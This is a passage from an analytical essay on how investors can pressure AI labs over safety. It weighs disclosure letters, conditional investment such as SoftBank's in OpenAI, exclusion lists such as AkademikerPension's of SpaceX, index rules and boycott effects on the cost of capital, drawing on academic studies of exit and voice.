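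Two or three requests would be enough for one letter. It could start by asking what powers the safety committee has, since OpenAI could describe them in a few pages and a buyer would obviously want to know who can halt the company's main product. The review needs the most notice, because OpenAI first has to agree on access and the reviewer may then take months.

The timetable depends on OpenAI, but the order of the steps does not:

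1. In January 2027 the lead investor writes privately to OpenAI's chair and to the chair of the Foundation's safety committee, and asks for a reply within 30 days.
2. If they refuse or do not answer, the coalition publishes the letter while the draft is still confidential.
3. Within three working days of the prospectus appearing, the lead investor publishes a list of which requests OpenAI has met.
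4. In the same week, the coalition writes to the SEC about any missing disclosure and to the underwriters about any statement it can show to be wrong.
5. Before OpenAI sets the price, each member tells the underwriters whether the unmet requests will affect its order.

The last three steps may have to fit into three or four weeks, so members should approve the draft letters in advance and authorize the lead investor to send them. If 20 funds each need a committee meeting to approve the wording, OpenAI could complete its share sale before they agree.

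## Refusing new money, excluding and selling

An investor that cuts its order for a lab's new shares withholds cash from the company. People often call this divestment, but they also use the word for putting a company on an exclusion list and for selling its shares to someone else. Those two steps usually don't reduce the company's cash.

| Act | What the company loses at once | What the investor gives up |
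|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy new shares or to lend | The investor's money, unless somebody else supplies it | Any profit, and the rights that come with the shares or loan |
| Putting the company on an exclusion list | Nothing, unless the investor would have bought new shares | The freedom to buy later, often through outside managers too |
| Selling existing shares | Nothing, because the buyer pays the seller | Votes, legal rights and access |

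Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the rest went to existing holders who sold shares. If an investor withheld money from the offering, Anthropic therefore had to find almost all of it elsewhere. The shares closed at $88.91 the following day. Zinner points out that investors were by then trading with each other, so Anthropic raised nothing from those trades.

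Holders of private shares may be unable to sell them. Before its listing, Anthropic treated any transfer without its board's approval as void, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors weigh in on pre-IPO risks in the wake of Anthropic announcement* (2026).

### OpenAI in November 2023

Sam Altman's return to OpenAI is the strongest case of investors without votes getting their way at a lab. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed him as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

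Forbes reported the next day that investors hoped to make the board's position untenable with a revolt by senior researchers, a refusal by Microsoft to provide computing credits, and possibly a lawsuit. The lawsuit was the weakest threat, because OpenAI had warned investors in writing that its duty to its mission came before any duty to make them a profit.

Microsoft's threat was more serious because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Semafor also reported that Microsoft had not yet handed over much of the promised investment, a large part of which was computing credits. But Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, so cutting off the credits would have hurt its own business.

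The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees that valued the company at about $86 billion, and it could threaten to withdraw. OpenAI would have lost no cash, since the employees were the sellers. The employees would have lost a chance to sell their shares, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it soon had jobs ready for the rest of the staff. This removed most of the financial risk of threatening to resign, and nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter threatening to leave. The directors faced losing both the people who built the models and the computers that ran them. Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return, and only one of the four who had removed him stayed on the board.

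The job offers probably mattered more than the withheld money. A company can look for another investor, but replacing 700 people would have taken OpenAI far longer. An investor who can only withhold money should not expect the same result.

The pressure was also against the board, whose job was to put the mission before profit. Investors wanted the commercial plan to continue, as did employees with shares to sell. An investor who asks for a slower release would be asking those employees to accept less money. Some might agree, but the 2023 case gives no reason to expect that nearly all of them would.

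### SoftBank's conditional billions

In March 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank wrote a threat of this kind into a contract. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, to be made in two payments, according to its annual report. The first payment, of $10 billion, arrived in April. SoftBank was to supply $22.5 billion of the second and other investors $7.5 billion.

The second payment depended on OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional for-profit company. If OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, SoftBank could cut its own total from $30 billion to $20 billion, and OpenAI could look for other investors, Fortune (2025) reported. Investors would hold notes that converted to ordinary equity only after the restructuring, according to NBC Philadelphia. SoftBank's board kept the condition when it approved the final $22.5 billion, The Information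 reported. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* confirms that the money arrived on 26 December and raised SoftBank's stake to about 11%.

OpenAI had planned to restructure before the SoftBank deal, so SoftBank did not have to persuade it. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round had already won the right to ask for their money back if it failed to restructure within two years. SoftBank's condition probably made delay more expensive without changing the goal. It also did not settle every detail of the restructuring. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still paid.

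The contract is nevertheless a very good model for writing a demand. It named a sum, a date and an event that anyone could check, and SoftBank could carry out its threat while remaining an investor. An investor concerned about safety could make its second payment depend on the lab publishing an outside review by a certain date. The lab will accept such a clause only if the money would be hard to replace.

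Suppose an investor offers $1 billion for new shares on a condition that would cost the lab $50 million to meet. If another buyer would pay more than $950 million for the same shares without the condition, the lab is better off selling to that buyer. An investor can therefore extract concessions worth at most roughly what it would cost the lab to replace that investor.

### How much outside money Anthropic needs

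Anthropic can currently replace one investor at almost no cost. By mid-2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's calculation from the S-1. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The listing and concurrent private sale then raised about $117 billion after fees, bringing the total to about $248 billion, not counting any other change in Anthropic's cash since June.

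If every buyer had refused Anthropic's offering, the company could still have paid its bills, but it would have had to slow its expansion or return to private investors. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. The cash it had before listing would have covered them 1.9 times, and the total after listing covers them 3.5 times. Customers also paid Anthropic $17.0 billion in the third quarter.

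Anthropic's IPO also had plenty of buyers. Six days before pricing, orders were about six times the shares on offer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*, 2026). By 16 November the figure was close to seven, ahead of SpaceX at the same stage (Dina, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace*, 2026). Orders eventually reached almost $500 billion for $81 billion of stock.

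Those orders exaggerate real demand because they are not binding and investors request more shares than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*. But even if real demand was only half as large, two thirds of it could have disappeared and every share would still have sold. The price rose even though some professional investors objected to it. Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, interviewed by Krudy (2026) for *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, called it "too rich for our tastes".

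Refusing new money could become a stronger step later. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It must pay those bills even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Williams thinks Anthropic can pay easily if revenue keeps growing very fast but may struggle if demand is close to its limit.

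An investor can track Anthropic's need for new money by dividing its cash by the commitments due in the next twelve months, using the company's quarterly reports. If the ratio falls from 3.5 towards 1 while revenue stalls, Anthropic will probably need new money, and investors may be harder to find. That would be the time to attach a condition to new investment, but doing so carelessly would be dangerous, because a lab short of money might cut safety testing before anything that brings in revenue.

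OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic to pressure from investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to lower its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion. A company that lowers its price has fewer eager buyers than it hoped for, so a large investor's conditions should carry more weight at OpenAI.

### Suppliers that also invest

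Computing power is harder to replace than cash. Dario Amodei called it "the deepest business dilemma" while marketing Anthropic's shares, and the company's results support him. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, at well above its long-term contract prices. Those purchases were one of the two main reasons it went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss. A supplier that held back capacity would push Anthropic to buy more on short-term contracts.

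Several suppliers are also shareholders, and some have made their investments conditional. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing, and the rest still depends on those deliveries. Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing counted towards $20 billion it had agreed to provide under certain conditions. Both arrangements resemble SoftBank's, but the disclosed conditions concern business, not safety.

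The suppliers that could put the most pressure on a lab also have the most to lose by doing so. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and Google's shares in Anthropic were worth roughly $190 billion at the offer price. If Google withheld capacity to slow Anthropic down, it would damage both its cloud business and the value of its shares. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) wrote that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would suffer as a business and lose the support of a major shareholder. Microsoft was in the same position with OpenAI in 2023, and it used its power to get OpenAI running normally again.

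### AkademikerPension and SpaceX

An exclusion list is a public record of companies an investor will not hold. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, which manages about $25 billion for university graduates, added SpaceX to its list shortly before the company went public in June 2026. The fund explains its reasons in *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026), a three-page decision dated 4 June.

The first reason is control. The fund objected to Elon Musk's voting power, which has no end date and far exceeds his 42.5% economic interest, and to the terms on dismissal and arbitration. It also objected to a pay award of up to 200 million shares, each with ten votes, that no independent committee had approved.

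The second reason is SpaceX's treatment of its workers. Its Starbase site in Texas had 4.3 injuries per 100 employees in 2024, six times the median for comparable companies. SpaceX also dismissed eight employees who criticised sexism and harassment at work, then sued the labour agency that took up their case. The third reason is price. The fund could not justify a valuation above $1 trillion even on optimistic assumptions, and SpaceX was seeking about $1.8 trillion.

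The safety of xAI's models is not among the reasons for the decision, which mentions xAI only in describing what SpaceX owns. SpaceX's managers could not learn from the decision what an AI lab would have to do to satisfy the fund.

AkademikerPension did not contact SpaceX before excluding it. It judged that Musk's votes made the company immune to normal shareholder pressure, and cited its experience at Tesla, which it had excluded in 2025. This was a fair assessment, given how little the large American funds achieved with their letter in May. But without prior contact, the exclusion was never a threat. SpaceX had no chance to avoid it, and AkademikerPension's decision did not include any change that would reverse it.

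AkademikerPension's exclusion of SpaceX also applies to the outside managers who invest the fund's money, according to European Pensions' *Denmark's AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*. It also covers the part of the fund's portfolio that follows an index (Schwartzkopff, in *Danish pension blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'*). Without those two rules, the fund could have ended up owning SpaceX because an outside manager bought the shares or an index added them.

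Other Danish funds also declined to buy in the days before the listing (Rahbek, 2026, *Flere pensionsselskaber takker nej til Space X-aktie*). Velliv joined them on the day of the listing, citing the price and shareholders' limited influence. SpaceX still sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, the largest offering until then (B.T., 2026, *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX*).

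AkademikerPension's exclusion withheld little money compared with what SpaceX raised. If half of the fund's money were in listed shares and SpaceX would have made up 1% of those, the exclusion kept back $125 million, or about 0.17% of the amount raised. Much larger investors were willing to buy. By November, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund was concentrating its American shareholdings in SpaceX (AsianInvestor's *News Hub* (2026)).

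The decision may still prove right for the fund's members if SpaceX was as overpriced as the fund believed. The fund's chief investment officer, Anders Schelde, accepted that returns might differ from the market's for a while. He also expected the fund's index portfolio to hold OpenAI after a listing. Outside shareholders cannot elect OpenAI's directors either, so a fund that objects to shareholders having no power ought to explain why it accepts control by a foundation but not by a founder. It could make a case, since the Foundation has a public mission and two attorneys general supervise it.

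### Index funds

Most savers who own SpaceX did not choose it. Index providers decide when the funds that track their indexes must buy a newly listed lab. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, complained that millions of workers' savings would be "forced into SpaceX through index funds" (Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX*).

Index providers treated SpaceX differently. MSCI admitted it to its world index within about two weeks of the listing, and index managers everywhere were soon buying the shares (Nørgaard, 2026, *Space X giver passive investorer hovedbrud*). S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its twelve-month wait and its requirements on profits and publicly traded shares, which delayed SpaceX's entry to the S&P 500 (Colliander, 2026, *S&P stänger dörren*). The same wait would keep Anthropic out until November 2027 at the earliest.

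*Nu dubblas SpaceX vikt i fonderna* (Hannasdotter, 2026) reports that in September analysts expected SpaceX's weight in the Nasdaq-100 to rise from 1.28% to 2.82%. A $10 billion fund tracking the index would have to increase its holding from $128 million to $282 million, whatever its manager thought of Musk. The fund would buy the shares from other shareholders, so SpaceX would receive no cash. Such purchases still help a company to list, because investors will pay more in an offering if they know that index funds must buy from them later.

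An index provider's rule can therefore keep far more money out of a company than any one fund's exclusion list. Asset owners can respond to the providers' consultations and ask for longer waits before companies join an index, or for a minimum share of votes in public hands. Even such rules may not persuade founders to give up unequal voting rights. From 2017 to 2023, S&P refused to add new companies with unequal voting rights to the S&P 500, but founders including those of Airbnb and Palantir still listed their companies with them.

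To exclude a single lab, an owner can move its money to a separate account or a custom index. Storebrand, a Nordic asset manager, found its own solution, but Nørgaard says it gives the firm only a small degree of freedom. The cost of excluding a company depends on its weight in the index. If a fund omits a company that makes up 2.82% of the index and its shares outperform the rest by 50%, the fund falls about 1.4 percentage points behind. Trustees should accept the risk of such a shortfall beforehand, or they may reverse the exclusion at the worst moment.

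### Exit and voice in theory

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). The possibility of exit makes a complaint more forceful. But if leaving is easy, those who care most about quality leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. At a lab, investors worried about safety would sell their shares to investors who aren't worried about it.

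Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave some things. A parent who takes a child out of a bad school still lives among people whom the school educated. A pension fund that sells its stake in a lab after deciding that the lab's models could cause a catastrophe stops profiting from them, but its members and its other investments face the same danger as before. Exit therefore protects an investor from an overpriced share, but not from harm to everybody.

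Broccardo, Hart and Zingales used a formal model to compare exit (divestment and boycotts) with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). If most shareholders care even slightly about the people a company harms, voting produces the best outcome for society, while exit generally does not. If most care only about their own money, exit does more good than voting, though neither is likely to reach the best outcome.

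Even a little concern for other people can be enough for a shareholder to support a change that loses the company money. Suppose a change would cost a company $200 million and prevent $1 billion of harm to other people, a net gain of $800 million. A shareholder with 0.1% of the company would lose $200,000. If it expects to decide the vote, it should support the change as long as it values a dollar of other people's gain at more than $200,000 / $800 million, or a fortieth of a cent. Nearly everybody values other people's gains more than that.

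A controlling founder has far more to lose than a small shareholder. With 42.5% of the economic interest in SpaceX, Musk would lose $85 million from the same change. To support it, he would have to value a dollar of other people's gain at more than about 11 cents, over 400 times the value the small shareholder would need to place on it. He also decides the vote alone, so the other shareholders' generosity makes no difference.

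The case for voice in *Exit versus Voice* therefore applies well to Microsoft and Amazon, whose shareholders can win votes, but poorly to SpaceX. Exit is not a strong alternative at a founder-controlled lab, though, because it works by raising the company's cost of capital, and other investors can reverse most of that increase.

### How far a boycott moves the cost of capital

A company's cost of equity is the yearly return that investors expect for owning its shares. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen calculated how much a boycott raises it. When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the others must hold more of them. They want a higher return for the extra risk, so the price falls until the shares offer one.

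For investors who care only about return and risk, the result takes this form:

Δ = P × (s² / m²) × w × (1 − ρ²) × q / (1 − q)

- Δ is the rise in the company's cost of equity.
- P is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general over safe assets.
- s and m are the volatility of the company's shares and of the whole market.
- w is the company's share of the market's value.
- ρ is the correlation between the company's shares and all the others.
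- q is the fraction of investors' capital that takes part in the boycott.

A boycott matters more if the company is large and risky, if other shares are poor substitutes for its own, and if many investors join. The effect of more investors joining grows slowly at first, because when 10% of capital leaves, the remaining 90% has to increase its holding by only one ninth.

An AI company worth $1.5 trillion in a market worth $75 trillion would have a w of 2%. If P is 5%, the company's shares are three times as volatile as the market, and ρ is 0.5, everything except the last term comes to 0.05 × 9 × 0.02 × 0.75, or 0.675%.

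| Capital that joins the boycott | Rise in the yearly cost of equity |
|---|---|
| 0.03%, about the size of AkademikerPension | 0.0002 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.007 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.675 percentage points |

A boycott by a tenth of all capital would be larger than any that investors have organised against a lab. Suppose the company's shares are valued on a payout that grows by 5% a year, and investors discount it at 10%. Adding 0.075 percentage points to the discount rate lowers the price by about 1.5%. Anthropic received $91.6 billion for its shares, so it would have raised about $1.4 billion less. Its managers would notice the loss, but the late rush of orders raised the price by more than that.

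Extending the boycott to the whole industry has limited benefit. The industry's larger market share increases the effect, but an industry is less volatile than one company and more closely correlated with other shares, which reduces it. If AI companies made up 30% of the market, were one and a half times as volatile as the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with other shares, a boycott by 10% of capital would raise their cost of equity by about 0.135 percentage points.

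Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their result by looking at companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible firms, and could find no effect on the cost of capital. They estimate that socially minded investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

The formula is for listed shares, which anyone can buy, and assumes that the remaining investors are ready to take more. Neither condition holds in a private funding round. Few investors can supply $10 billion, and the lab may have only weeks to find another. SoftBank held a tiny share of the world's wealth but was providing three quarters of the money in its round.

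### Evidence that leaving can work

*The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies had fewer institutional shareholders than comparable companies and returned roughly 3% a year more to their owners. A boycott large and lasting enough to raise the companies' cost of capital could explain the higher returns. But *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) argued that the difference in returns largely disappears after allowing for these companies' high profitability and low investment.

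The boycott of apartheid South Africa is a useful test because it had strong public support. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found little visible effect on the share prices of companies with South African business and concluded that the investors who sold had mostly passed their shares to others.

Defenders of divestment often argue that its main effect is stigma. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury made this case in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013). They agreed that the direct financial effect is likely to be small, but found that nearly all the earlier campaigns they reviewed had led to restrictive laws. A stigmatised company may also find it harder to hire and win contracts. Such campaigns tend to gain support when politicians and the public are already turning against an industry, so these cases cannot show how much divestment itself contributed.

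Stigma might matter more to a lab than to a tobacco company, because the lab's few thousand sought-after employees can easily find work elsewhere. To create stigma, an exclusion has to name the conduct it condemns. A researcher at xAI has no reason to feel ashamed if a fund excludes the company over its share structure or an inflated price. If the fund excluded it for releasing a model without outside testing, and published what would reverse the decision, the researcher could at least ask a manager about it.

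The stronger evidence of a financial effect comes from lending. Green and Vallee found that companies that depended on banks that had promised to stop financing coal ended up with less debt and were more likely to retire coal power plants. A borrower usually relies on a few lenders who know its business, so a group of lenders to the labs' data centres that set the same condition might achieve more than a much larger group of shareholders. But coal was a shrinking industry when banks left it, and many lenders want to finance AI.

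Withholding money can also make a company behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their cost of capital rose, because cleaner production requires spending now for benefits later. Safety research also requires spending well before the benefits arrive. A boycott that reduced a lab's funding without stating what would end it might lead the lab to prioritise revenue and shrink its safety team.

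### When the threat is worth more than leaving

A lab has a reason to meet an investor's demand while doing so can still keep the investor's money, but not once the investor has left. Threatening to leave is therefore more useful than leaving when the lab needs the money soon, would have to pay to replace it and can meet the demand in time. All three conditions held for SoftBank in 2025. None of them holds for a pension fund placing a small order in an offering that is six times oversubscribed, so the fund should decide whether to buy based on the price and its members' interests rather than expecting to influence the lab.

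The threat also has to be believable, so trustees should approve it before anyone makes it. A fund will be easier to believe if it has declined a previous investment for the same reason, as will a limited partner that has already refused to invest in a general partner's next fund.

Exclusion can still put some pressure on a company if the company can get off the list by changing. *Socially Responsible Divestment*, by Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, shows that investors can do better by holding the companies in a harmful industry that have improved than by refusing the whole industry. A company that will stay on the list whatever it does gains nothing from changing. AkademikerPension could apply this to SpaceX by naming two or three changes that would lead the fund to reconsider the company.

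An investor that sells all its shares in a controlled lab may give up little voting power, but it also loses other rights and access. At Anthropic, it can no longer inspect the company's records or sue over the balance between profit and mission. If it buys back later, it has to start a new holding period before it can file a resolution. It also loses its place at meetings, and other shareholders may stop inviting it to joint campaigns. If the lab is private, it may never get another chance to invest.

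Most of these rights require only a small holding. A fund with $200 million of Anthropic shares could sell $197 million and keep $3 million, which is enough to file a resolution and, unless the share price falls by more than a third, to bring a balancing suit. The sale would remove 98.5% of the fund's financial risk and preserve nearly all of its legal rights. But the fund could not keep those shares and put Anthropic on an exclusion list that forbids any holding, so the trustees would have to decide whether the public statement made by exclusion matters more to them than the right to see what the directors read.
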